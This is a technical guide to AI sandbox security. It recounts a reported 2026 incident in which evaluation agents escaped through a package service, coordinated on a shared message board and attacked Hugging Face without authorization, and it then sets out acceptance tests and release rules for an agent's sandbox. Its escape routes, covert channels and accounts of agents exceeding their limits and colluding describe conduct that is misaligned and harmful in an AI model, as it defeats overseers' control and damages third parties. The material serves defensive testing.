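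The benchmark provides even less evidence about sandboxes with no known weakness. After the first round, Marchand and colleagues concluded that correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes "remain appropriate isolation for current models", because every escape had used a known weakness. But each container had a planted way out, so the models had little reason to look for an unknown one. The researchers also advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, which is the better advice now that an OpenAI model has found hundreds of new kernel flaws. To test whether correctly configured, up-to-date runtimes are adequate, evaluators would have to give strong models a large budget in a fully patched container with no planted weakness.

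## Isolation failures during AI cyber evaluations in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit software, and had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing so. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they were looking for the answers to their tasks and guessed that the company might have them. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that nearly 700 agents were involved.

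According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, two agents independently gained root in the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. When one of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agents got out through a service they were allowed to use. An exercise that tested only the boundary between sandbox and host would miss this route.

### Three assumptions that failed

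The first assumption to fail was that a sandbox without direct internet access would stay off the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes could contact only the company's own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog service that supplied the software packages agents needed. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download those packages, and agents found flaws that let them use it to send other requests and collect the responses. An owner who checks only the sandbox's own connections will miss this kind of route. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that limited network access doesn't stay limited for long.

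OpenAI also assumed that separate runs were isolated from each other, but many shared an Artifactory credential that let them write files there. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the storage into a message board without needing a vulnerability. They later used it to share other people's passwords and ways to reach the internet.

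Shared storage makes a rare discovery much more dangerous. Suppose that each of 500 runs has an independent 1% chance of finding a way out. If the runs can't communicate, about five will find one. The chance that at least one run does so is about 99%, and with a message board, that run can tell the other 499. Sharing also spoils the measurement, because a score no longer reflects what one agent can do alone.

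The third assumption was that the repair in early July had cut off the agents' internet access. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked known vulnerable paths and restricted what agents could request. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service. The rebuilt service also accepted some writes from users who hadn't logged in, so the agents soon had a new message board. Repeating only the old attack would have made the repair look successful. After finding a serious flaw in a service, a team should look for others in it before reconnecting any sandbox.

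Rebuilding the service couldn't remove what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack while the first message board and the internet route were open. Agents running this model set up the second board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, models sometimes received rewards after exploiting their environment when their proper tools weren't working. Before reusing a repaired range, a team should therefore check whether the model was trained on the faulty version.

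Key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service's storage also survived the clean-up. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access. A clean-up has to remove the intruder's accounts and replace every key the intruder could have read.

### Tasks that could not be solved

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. Many of the agents responded to a blocked task by examining the environment around it, as o1 did in 2024 when its target had failed to start.

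Most of the agents already had the correct flag, but some kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include that check, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

An exercise should therefore include at least one task that can't be solved, with decoys around the sandbox that record any attempt to use them. It is a good sign if the agent reports the fault and stops. If it starts probing the decoys, the exercise has revealed behavior that solvable tasks might never have shown. The agent should have its normal instructions during this test, because they can greatly affect the result. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of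 more than 100.

### From the first alert to disclosure

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
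| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI hadn't noticed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of the package service's credentials | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
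| 20 July | Investigators found evidence of a link to Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | Published a first account |

Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The 27 June alert is the most useful part of this record for exercise designers, because OpenAI would have passed an exercise that counts an alert as a success. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders understood that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. But they let the run continue, and another 22 days passed before OpenAI began shutting the evaluation down. A scan may not have seemed alarming because the agents' assignment was hacking.

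OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they didn't cover these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitors would probably give less warning of the next incident, because OpenAI had by then improved their ability to recognize this kind of behaviour.

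### What OpenAI promised and what it carried out

OpenAI's August report includes a plan of action. The table compares its promises with the progress OpenAI had reported by late November.

| Area | Promised in August | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Connections only to approved destinations; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs, apart from a controlled caching service; firewalls that a run can't change | Frontier models train without live internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet |
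| Confined execution | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code; separate network limits for the sandbox and the cluster; safer supporting services | Restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries are in place |
| Automated security testing | OpenAI's own models regularly attack the research environment and check its controls | Initial assessments had begun in August |
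| Monitoring | More sensors, decoys and automatic checks; review of models' reasoning wherever they use tools | Monitoring covers all internal uses that involve tools |
| Incident response | Severity levels that trigger escalation; named teams; clear authority to pause and restart; a company-wide way to stop evaluations | A central system can stop research jobs, and each job that runs agents needs an approved safety case |

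OpenAI described most of this progress on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes the layers of isolation, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) covers the automatic stop, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) the monitoring.

On 20 July, much earlier than the plan, OpenAI began requiring microVMs for all sandboxes in the affected research environment. It then removed Artifactory, the package service the agents had used to get out, from that environment. The removal did more to close this route, because microVMs would not have stopped the agents from contacting a service they had permission to use.

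The new network controls failed at least once. On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published the plan, a research model in training got limited internet access through a configuration flaw in DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses. IT之家 reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This was very different from its decision in June, which suggests that OpenAI had improved its response to isolation failures more than the isolation itself.

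OpenAI then decided to train its frontier models offline, using a large stored collection of web pages instead of the live internet. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that Anthropic doubts this approach, because complex web research is hard to simulate offline and isolating training infrastructure is difficult and expensive. Working offline is easier for an ordinary coding agent, since its owner can often download the packages and documentation beforehand.

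The most concrete change is the central stopping system that OpenAI announced on 9 November in *Control Room*. Each research job sends an identification number with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks the number with Control Room, which refuses further output once somebody has stopped the job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in this software because the code of individual research jobs changes too often to carry a critical safeguard. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because a cache holds recent permissions.

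Those 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring surfacing a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish a false alarm before they are expected to pause the run, so the whole process can take about an hour. In July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first got one of its servers to reveal its settings. The automatic stop on internet contact is therefore probably more useful than shortening the 35 seconds further.

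CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process can continue after Control Room cuts off the model's output. A script that an agent has already started might also keep running, so an owner also needs a way to freeze the sandbox.

Nearly all the evidence that OpenAI kept its promises comes from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or acted on false alarms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run, and that three other organizations will examine its models and alignment tests. It also reports a lawsuit by California, which alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control.

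Safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a risk is acceptable, are also still developing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives early guidelines and describes fully rigorous safety cases as a goal the company was working towards. A safety case approved in November may therefore be much less thorough than one in aviation, where the practice is established.

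### Ordinary errors or new capability

Many critics think OpenAI made basic mistakes. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring." *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (Сизов, 2026) reports criticism of OpenAI's network security. Techniques de l'Ingénieur argues that the agents were no cleverer than a human expert but found classic weaknesses, such as reusable keys and poorly separated secrets, extremely quickly. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the security researcher Hamiel urged his colleagues to keep the event in perspective in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026).

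OpenAI emphasizes what the models could do. OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" in its July disclosure, and later described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also considers it the first publicly known attack of its kind, and complains that few people will acknowledge the implications. The agents found and combined several unknown flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face's software. They went from running code in one Hugging Face container to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

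The critics are largely right that the incident began with design errors. A careful reviewer could have found the shared credential, the writable common storage and the service's broad internet access in May. But these errors don't explain why the rebuilt service, with its known flaws blocked, lasted only two days. It failed that quickly because the attackers could find new flaws fast. OpenAI has an interest in stressing the attackers' ability, since it makes the failure look less avoidable and the models more impressive.

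Rebuilding the faulty environment on an isolated range and running an older, weaker model in it could separate the two explanations. If that model also escaped, the configuration would explain most of what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, provides only weak evidence, because its agents could read discoveries that the stronger model's agents had posted.

Other failures required less skill from the models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes those breaches to misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI also reported a case at an outside evaluator in which the models had internet access by mistake and didn't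 have to break out of anything. Attempting a single connection from inside the sandbox before the run, which any acceptance test should include, would have revealed that mistake.

A sandbox's owner should look for ordinary errors first because they are easy to find. The July incident is a good reason to go further and assume that every service the sandbox can use has an unknown flaw.

### What to add to an exercise

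Five test items follow from these failures. None of them requires an exploit.

| Item | Root cause and precondition | Harmless test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed services | A service has wider network access than the sandbox, and the sandbox can contact it | From the service's own machine, try to connect to a listener that the tester owns outside the approved destinations | Limit the service to named destinations, or load the packages in advance and disconnect it |
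| Shared state | Several runs can write to a place that others can read | Leave a marker in one run and look for it from another | Separate storage for each run; read-only access to anything they share |
| Credentials | Runs share a credential, or it allows more than they need | Try a dummy run's credential in another run, and again after the first has ended; then try to write a marker with it | A short-lived credential for each run, with read access only |
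| Alert handling | Responders treat suspicious activity as a normal part of the evaluation | During an evaluation, scan a machine that the tester owns, without warning the responders | A written rule that certain alerts pause the run until somebody clears them |
| Authority to stop a run | Nobody on duty is sure that they may stop it, or the stop doesn't reach everything | Order a stop of a dummy run at an unannounced hour | A named person on every shift; a stop that works outside the run's own code |

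The test of allowed services starts on the service's machine because the team should assume that an agent can take the service over. Starting in the sandbox would show only whether known routes are closed. The team should repeat the test for every service the sandbox needs, including DNS. The services around a sandbox need the same updates as the sandbox, so the team should also check what their hosts are running. On 19 July, agents escaped from one of Artifactory's own containers through a kernel flaw that was already public and gained root on the host.

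A red team needs at least two simultaneous runs to test for shared state, so an exercise with a single agent can't detect a message board. The team should check places such as package stores, caches, logs and any web page that several runs can edit. Even a list of file names can carry a message if agents can choose the names. The team should also leave a harmless instruction in a shared place and see whether an agent follows it. In July, one agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, but went ahead after another agent posted its approval.

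For alert handling, the referee records what the responders decided, why, and how long they took. This test works best during a real hacking evaluation, when a scan looks least unusual. If the responders let the run continue, the referee should ask what they would have needed to see to stop it. A vague answer means the written rule needs revising. The referee should also check whether the responders would have learned of an earlier observation by another team, since OpenAI's responders in July didn't know what colleagues had seen in May.

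The dummy run can test a stop by logging the time every second, both from the model's own commands and from a background script. The last entries show when each actually ended. Whoever is on duty that night should order the stop, using only their normal instructions and access.

The team should also practise restarting evaluations after a break-in. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after finding an administrator-level break-in, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. The referee can announce that the known flaw is fixed and see what evidence the team demands before it restarts the runs. At a minimum, somebody should have searched the repaired service for other flaws, replaced its keys and repeated the tests in the table. Preferably, the person who approves the restart should not be someone whose research is on hold until then.

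## Checking a sandbox configuration before deployment

Someone setting up a new sandbox faces much the same decision as a team restarting evaluations after a break-in: how much evidence to demand before an agent goes to work. An invented case can show what an acceptance test involves. A small company wants a coding agent to fix bugs in its invoicing software. Besides a shell, the agent gets:

- a project folder with a copy of the source code;
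- access to a package mirror, a server on the company's network that stores copies of the open-source packages the software uses;
- the use of one credential, a token for the company's code-hosting service, to submit changes for review.

The agent works in a Docker container that has its own virtual machine, which the company deletes after each job. In the company's design, a proxy on another machine adds the token to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees it.

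Only reading through its settings would cause the company to miss any difference between the design and what Docker started. Published research is little help with such mistakes. Rashidi found that the enforcement mechanisms in a survey of 39 papers all assume an honest policy author, and that errors in writing the policy remain unaddressed.

### How much isolation the agent needs

AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation on three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the host or damaging it. Network isolation controls its contact with other systems. AISI wrote the protocol for people who evaluate models, but the axes fit a deployed agent just as well. AISI expects the senior person responsible and the technical leads to choose the level of isolation case by case, with more secure sandboxes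 for more capable models and higher stakes. AISI's engineering playbook of June 2026 also matches containment to the risk of the work.

**Tooling** can't be tightly restricted in this case, because an agent that compiles and tests code needs a shell that runs almost anything. The company considers a list of forbidden commands but decides against it. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a project in which a language model proposed ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and the software tested each bypass in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The company therefore gives the agent an unrestricted shell but no browser or email.

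Host isolation has to be strong because the agent has such open access to tools and will run code that nobody has reviewed, both its own and that of the packages it installs. AISI's toolkit has plugins for Docker, Kubernetes and full virtual machines, and AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. The company runs the container inside a virtual machine because a kernel flaw could defeat the container alone. The virtual machine holds nothing worth stealing except the project folder.

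**Network** isolation is easy to make strict, because the agent needs only two destinations, the mirror and the proxy.

The company records these choices and the reasons for them. Anyone who later wants to give the agent internet access so that it can read documentation needs to know that the open shell is acceptable partly because the network is closed.

### Turning claims into tests

The statement "the agent runs in a secure container" is too vague to test. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends writing enforceable claims instead of naming a technology, and stating the evidence each claim requires. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* includes a table of what an agent can and can't reach, which is a simple model for a list of such claims. The things it can't reach include host processes and secrets that nobody has explicitly passed in, and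 each of them can become a test.

The company ends up with eight claims. Every probe is harmless because it uses a marker file, a dummy token or a test host that the company owns. The last column describes a deliberately weakened copy of the sandbox, in which the same probe should report a failure.

| Claim | Probe | Expected result | Weakened copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can change host files only in the project folder | As root in the container, look for a marker file beside the project folder and try to change it | The marker keeps its text | Share the parent folder as well |
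| The agent can't change project files that control programs outside the sandbox | Try to add a comment to each file, then to replace the folder that holds it | Both attempts fail | Make these files and folders writable |
| The container has only the rights on an approved list | On the host, look up the capabilities, system-call filter, AppArmor profile and user mapping of the agent's process | They match the list | Add one capability |
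| The agent can contact only the mirror and the proxy | Try to reach the test host by name and by address | The test host and its name server log nothing | Use Docker's default network |
| The mirror passes no requests on to the internet | Request a package with an invented name | The firewall logs no outgoing request | Let the mirror fetch missing packages |
| The agent can't read the token | Substitute a dummy token and search for it in everything the agent can read | The search finds nothing | Put the dummy in an environment variable |
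| The agent can use the token only to submit changes to one repository | Through the proxy, try to read a second repository that contains only a marker | The proxy refuses and logs the attempt | Add the second repository to the proxy's rules |
| The agent can't exceed its share of memory | Run a program that needs slightly more than the limit | The kernel stops the program | Raise the limit above the program's needs |

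The second claim follows NVIDIA's recommendation to block writes to configuration files wherever they are. These files can control hooks, which are scripts that another program starts automatically, or connect the agent to tools on the developer's machine. Such hooks and tools often run outside the sandbox. The probe also tries to replace the folder containing the file, because a rule may protect only the file.

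The test host's log is better evidence for the network claim than the probe's results from inside the sandbox. In some of METR's sandboxes, a proxy accepts each connection before reaching the destination, so a port scan reports every port as open. Name lookups there also return a stand-in address whether or not the host exists. A probe that counts an accepted connection as a leak would raise a false alarm on a sandbox that works.

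The package mirror needs its own test because a permitted service can carry data out of the sandbox. METR's proxy normally allows only three kinds of web request, with at most one byte of content, but METR points out that this doesn't limit what the address or headers can carry. If the mirror looks up unknown packages on the internet, an agent can send out a short message by requesting a package with an invented name.

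One of AI Engineer's questions, what happens if isolation fails, is harder to turn into a probe, so the company answers it by reasoning through the consequences. An agent with root on the virtual machine would have the source code and could use the proxy within its rules, and the company can tolerate both. But the agent could also attack the package mirror, which the developers' laptops use too, and an altered package there would reach all of them. The company therefore gives the agent a separate mirror.

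### Proving that a probe can fail

A probe that reports "blocked" may be broken. If the container image lacks the program that the network test uses to connect, the test will find no leak even if the sandbox allows all network traffic.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 ready-made tests. These label an action "denied" if it meets a permission error or if it doesn't return the expected outcome, so a missing software library might look like good isolation. Rabin and colleagues also ran tests directly on a research laptop, where all the network tests and the attempt to shut the machine down succeeded. They reported this as a warning to researchers who run untrusted code on their own computers. It also shows that those tests can succeed when nothing blocks them, which makes the blocked results from their sandbox more credible.

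A copy of the sandbox with one changed setting is a more precise control than a laptop, which differs from the sandbox in many ways. The company builds each weakened copy on a disposable virtual machine with dummy data and no real token. If the probe doesn't detect the fault in the copy, its result on the real sandbox is invalid.

A working probe sometimes fails against the weakened copy because another layer blocks it. For example, when the company puts the copy on Docker's default network, a firewall on the virtual machine may still stop the connection. This shows that the firewall works but leaves Docker's own setting untested, so the company then needs a second copy on the default network with the firewall also turned off.

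A probe should attempt the real action wherever that is safe. Rabin and colleagues mostly inferred from access rights whether code could change files, since a real deletion might have done damage. But this inference can be wrong, because AppArmor or SELinux may block a write that the file's permissions allow. The tester can safely try to overwrite a marker file because it has no value.

Rabin and colleagues also had small language models write tests. Only about 16% of the output was valid code, or 40% after they removed explanatory text. Current models would do far better, but valid code can still test the wrong thing, so the company should run model-written tests against the same weakened copy of the sandbox as any other test.

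### The test that failed

Seven of the eight claims pass. The eighth fails because the token search, which should find nothing, finds the dummy token in two places. One is an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts), which the company's container template had set for an older tool that no longer needs it. The other is the project folder's Git settings, where the script that copies the source code had saved the repository's address with the token in it.

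Rabin and colleagues were similarly surprised when they tested Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff ran untrusted code under gVisor and Kubernetes' Restricted policy, and blocked nearly all network traffic. They still found environment variables containing keys, network addresses and hashes, and the team then reviewed whether the container needed them. gVisor and network rules don't affect what an operator passes to the container.

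The company removes the variable from the template and changes the script to save the address without the token. The proxy was already running, so the agent loses nothing. Docker Sandboxes use the same approach, and Docker's *Isolation layers* lists a credential proxy as one of five layers, with the hypervisor, the network, the Docker Engine and the workspace. According to the University of Cambridge, if a user signs in to Claude from inside such a sandbox, the token stays on the host.

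The company also revokes the real token and issues a new one. The real token was in both places during earlier trials, so any agent that worked in the sandbox then could have copied it.

For the retest, the company creates a new container from the corrected template with a new dummy token, and the search finds nothing. The search does find the token in the weakened copy, where it is stored in an environment variable, but this proves only that the search covers environment variables. The company therefore makes another copy with the token in the Git settings, and the search finds it there too. The tester also searches for the usual encoded forms of the token, because programs often store credentials in forms that a plain-text search would miss.

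Then the agent does an ordinary job and submits a change through the proxy, to confirm that the repair hasn't broken its normal work.

Hiding the token doesn't limit what the agent can do with it, so the company repeats the test with the second repository. METR's proxy can set such limits because each of its rules can specify a host, the permitted request types and paths, and a credential. A rule that named only the host would let the agent do everything the token permits.

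### What the existing tools check

The company could have started from ready-made tools. They answer different questions, so a good result from one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

SandboxEval checks what a program can do in the sandbox. Of its 51 tests, 19 try to learn about the system, 17 try to manipulate files, eight try to communicate with the outside and seven simulate harmful operations such as filling the disk. It is a useful source of probes for the company's list and can reveal things nobody had thought to check, as it did with Dyff's variables. Many of its findings are harmless, such as access to the time zone, which most programs have, so someone has to decide which results matter.

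SandboxBench uses an AI agent as the attacker. AISI provides 15 challenges: eight escapes, three attempts to get data past network restrictions and four searches for credentials. An escape counts only if the agent writes a particular text to a file on the host, and a separate container checks for that text. Reading a host file isn't enough, so an owner with secrets on the host should add a flag there. An owner can also replace AISI's container with their own and see whether the agent gets out.

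If the agent fails, SandboxBench reports "Contained". AISI explains that this can mean either that the sandbox blocked the technique or that the agent never successfully attempted it. Some failures in its published results came from gaps in the test set-up, so they aren't evidence that a boundary held. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same five of the seven escapes with planted weaknesses. They failed one of the other two because the container lacked files needed to compile a kernel module. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed to get credentials from a cloud metadata service because the test set-up didn't include one.

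False alarms also seem possible. In the data-theft challenges, AISI's scorer looks for the secret in the agent's output, but the agent can also read the secret from a file in its container. An agent that only printed the file might be credited with the theft, so the company should check its test host's log instead. It should also be careful with AISI's example of a hardened container, which turns off system-call filtering and makes a custom filter optional.

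A third approach rates the design. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, scores products on seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. The strength of each layer runs from 0 to 4:

- 0 means no enforcement.
- 1 means that the agent can ignore the restriction.
- 2 means that separate software enforces it.
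- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4 means that the thing to protect, or the way to attack it, doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

E2B, a service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, scores 4 for isolation from the host but 1 for credentials, because agents can read secrets in environment variables. The invoicing company's first version had the same imbalance. georgebuilds thinks the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and warns that it gives a false sense of security.

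The scoring guide reproduced in aliathiullah's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* distinguishes evidence from hands-on tests, source code, documentation and inference. It calls a score without hands-on testing preliminary and warns against treating it as a security audit. If a protection is off by default, the headline score still reflects the product with the protection on. A high score therefore describes what a product can do, which may differ from what the company has deployed.

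The scale is also coarse. An ordinary container with a system-call filter can score 3 for separation, the same as gVisor, although gVisor exposes much less of the host's kernel. When products are combined, the taxonomy takes the higher score on each layer. This is valid only if the products don't interfere with each other and neither depends on a part that the other exposes, as AppArmor depended on runc.

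The taxonomy has its own test program, ast-probe, which runs inside a sandbox and scores what it finds there. If it finds no credentials, it reports that it can't assess that layer instead of giving it a full score. This is sensible, because testing an empty container doesn't show whether a token would be safe in one. ast-probe may mistake some virtual machines for unprotected computers, and it can't detect logging that happens outside the sandbox.

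| Tool | Who or what does the checking | What a good result means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEval | 51 scripted tests | The listed actions failed, or probably would have | Whether each test could have succeeded; flaws in the runtime or kernel |
| SandboxBench | An AI agent with up to 15 challenges | This agent did not succeed | Whether it made a competent attempt |
| Agent Sandbox Taxonomy | A reviewer, often working from documentation | The product can protect these layers | Whether the deployed settings match |
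| ast-probe | A program inside the sandbox | The protections visible from inside are active | Everything outside the sandbox |

None of these replaces the company's own list, because SandboxEval doesn't specify which two destinations the agent should reach, and a taxonomy score can't show whether the Git settings contain a token.

### What zero escapes can prove

The probes check for holes the company has thought of. To look for others, the company has a strong model attack a copy of the sandbox that runs inside a second, more secure sandbox. The model may never get out of the copy.

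The Wilson interval used for SandboxEscapeBench also works here. With no successes, its upper limit reduces to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *n* is the number of runs. For 95% confidence, *z*² is 3.84, so the limit is:

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

This is roughly the highest escape rate compatible with the result. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But an agent in daily use gets many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The last column shows this probability for 20 attempts, with *p* set to the upper limit.

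| Clean runs | Upper limit per attempt | Chance of at least one escape in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| 90 | 4.1% | 57% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 22% |

Five clean runs guarantee almost nothing, and even 90 are consistent with an escape rate that would matter in practice. To keep the chance of any escape in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the company would need about 75,000 clean runs. It is better to rely mainly on the probes, each of which checks one setting conclusively, and to use the attack runs to look for unexpected problems.

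A report of no escapes means little without the number of runs. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that none of the security company's offensive agents has escaped its intended sandbox in extensive testing. To estimate an escape rate from that result, a reader would need to know how many attempts the agents made and whether they could escape from a sandbox with a known vulnerability.

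The company has to exclude runs in which the model refused or gave up early from the count. If 30 of 90 runs are excluded, *n* is 60 and the limit rises to 6.0%. The company should also let the model attack some of the weakened copies, which serve the same purpose as the controls in AgentEscapeBench.

The formula also assumes independent runs, but runs against one configuration all meet the same holes, and a model tends to miss the same ones each time. Survey researchers have a rough correction for results that come in similar groups. With *m* runs per group and a correlation *r* between runs in the same group, *n* runs are worth about as much as

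*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Suppose that the company uses three models for 30 runs each, and that *r* is 0.5. The 90 runs are then worth about six, and the upper limit is 40% instead of 4.1%. If it instead uses 30 different combinations of model, instructions and starting account, with three runs each and the same *r*, the 90 runs are worth 45 and the limit is about 8%. Varying the attackers therefore improves the evidence at little extra cost.

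The value of *r* in this example is invented, and the company can't estimate it from its own clean runs because identical results have no variation to measure. Exercises with planted holes can give some idea of how often a model's successes and failures cluster.

Test runs can't rule out flaws that the attackers don't know about and can't find, however many runs there are. The results show only what particular models could do on a particular day. When somebody publishes a new way out, the chance of escape may jump from almost zero to almost one, even though the sandbox hasn't changed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service. Forkast's *Sandbox escape* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-65617. A company that tested the same service that spring with a weaker model could have had 300 clean runs and still have been vulnerable.

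### The release rule

The company writes its rule before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit them. It will deploy the agent only if:

- every probe gives the expected result on the exact configuration that the company will deploy;
- every probe detects the fault in its weakened copy;
- 90 attack runs, with varied attackers, end without an escape, and a reviewer has confirmed that the attackers kept trying;
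- the same attackers can escape from copies with obvious weaknesses;
- the agent can still do its normal work;
- the technical lead and the manager who would answer for an incident both sign the record, which lists the version of every component.

The figure of 90 is a judgement about cost, and a company with more at stake should choose a higher one. Fixing the number in advance matters more, because a team that can stop whenever it likes will be tempted to stop while the record is still clean.

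A single verified escape blocks the release, however many other runs are clean. Even one escape in 90 runs is too many, because others can use the same route once they know it. After the repair, the count of clean runs restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested a different configuration.

If a probe fails and the company can't remove the access without breaking the agent's work, it has to change the claim and reconsider the three axes. For example, if the agent needs a documentation site, the company can permit it, but has to name the site in the claim and decide whether the unrestricted shell is still acceptable.

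### What should trigger a new test

The signed record applies to one combination of components. Six kinds of change make at least part of it invalid.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The new version may contain other flaws or expose new interfaces | The rights and memory probes; the attack runs after a major upgrade |
| Container runtime | It sets up the mounts and applies most of the restrictions | All probes, in a newly created container |
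| Image | New tools, start-up scripts or stored secrets may have come with it | The token search, the rights probe and the agent's normal work |
| Mounts | One extra line can expose host files | Both file probes and the token search |
| Model | The new model may find a hole that the old one missed | The attack runs, with the new model among the attackers |
| Token budget | The agent has longer to explore and to recover from mistakes | The attack runs, at the new budget |

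The agent software in the image can also have flaws. Rashidi describes two in Claude Code, both since patched. Before the user had agreed to trust a project, one flaw could run the project's code and the other could send out data, including Anthropic API keys. An owner who updates the agent software should therefore repeat the token search even if nothing else in the image has changed.

A change of model is easy to overlook because the sandbox's files stay the same. Marchand and colleagues cite AISI figures that put leading models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at under 10% in 2023 and roughly 50% in 2025. Even if a sandbox contained last year's model, it is untested against this year's. If the model is hosted, the company should record the exact version and ask how the provider announces replacements.

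The token budget can affect security, though it may not look like a security setting. In SandboxEscapeBench, each doubling of the budget raised the average escape rate. Someone who raises it from 2.5 million to 10 million tokens so that the agent can finish longer jobs has doubled it twice. Running more agents at once has a related effect because it increases *k*.

A developer may add a mount to solve an urgent problem, or an automatic update may replace the runtime overnight, without anyone announcing the change. The scoring guide for the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy suggests running ast-probe in automated checks to detect such changes. The company can do the same with its own eight probes, which take a few minutes and also cover the mirror and the proxy. It runs them every night against a fresh container, and once a week against the weakened copies to check that the probes still work.

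When a maintainer publishes an advisory for the runtime, the mirror's software or anything else on the signed record, the company should also check that day whether it has an affected version. If it does and no patch is available, the approval lapses, and the agent does not run until the company has closed the route of attack in some other way.
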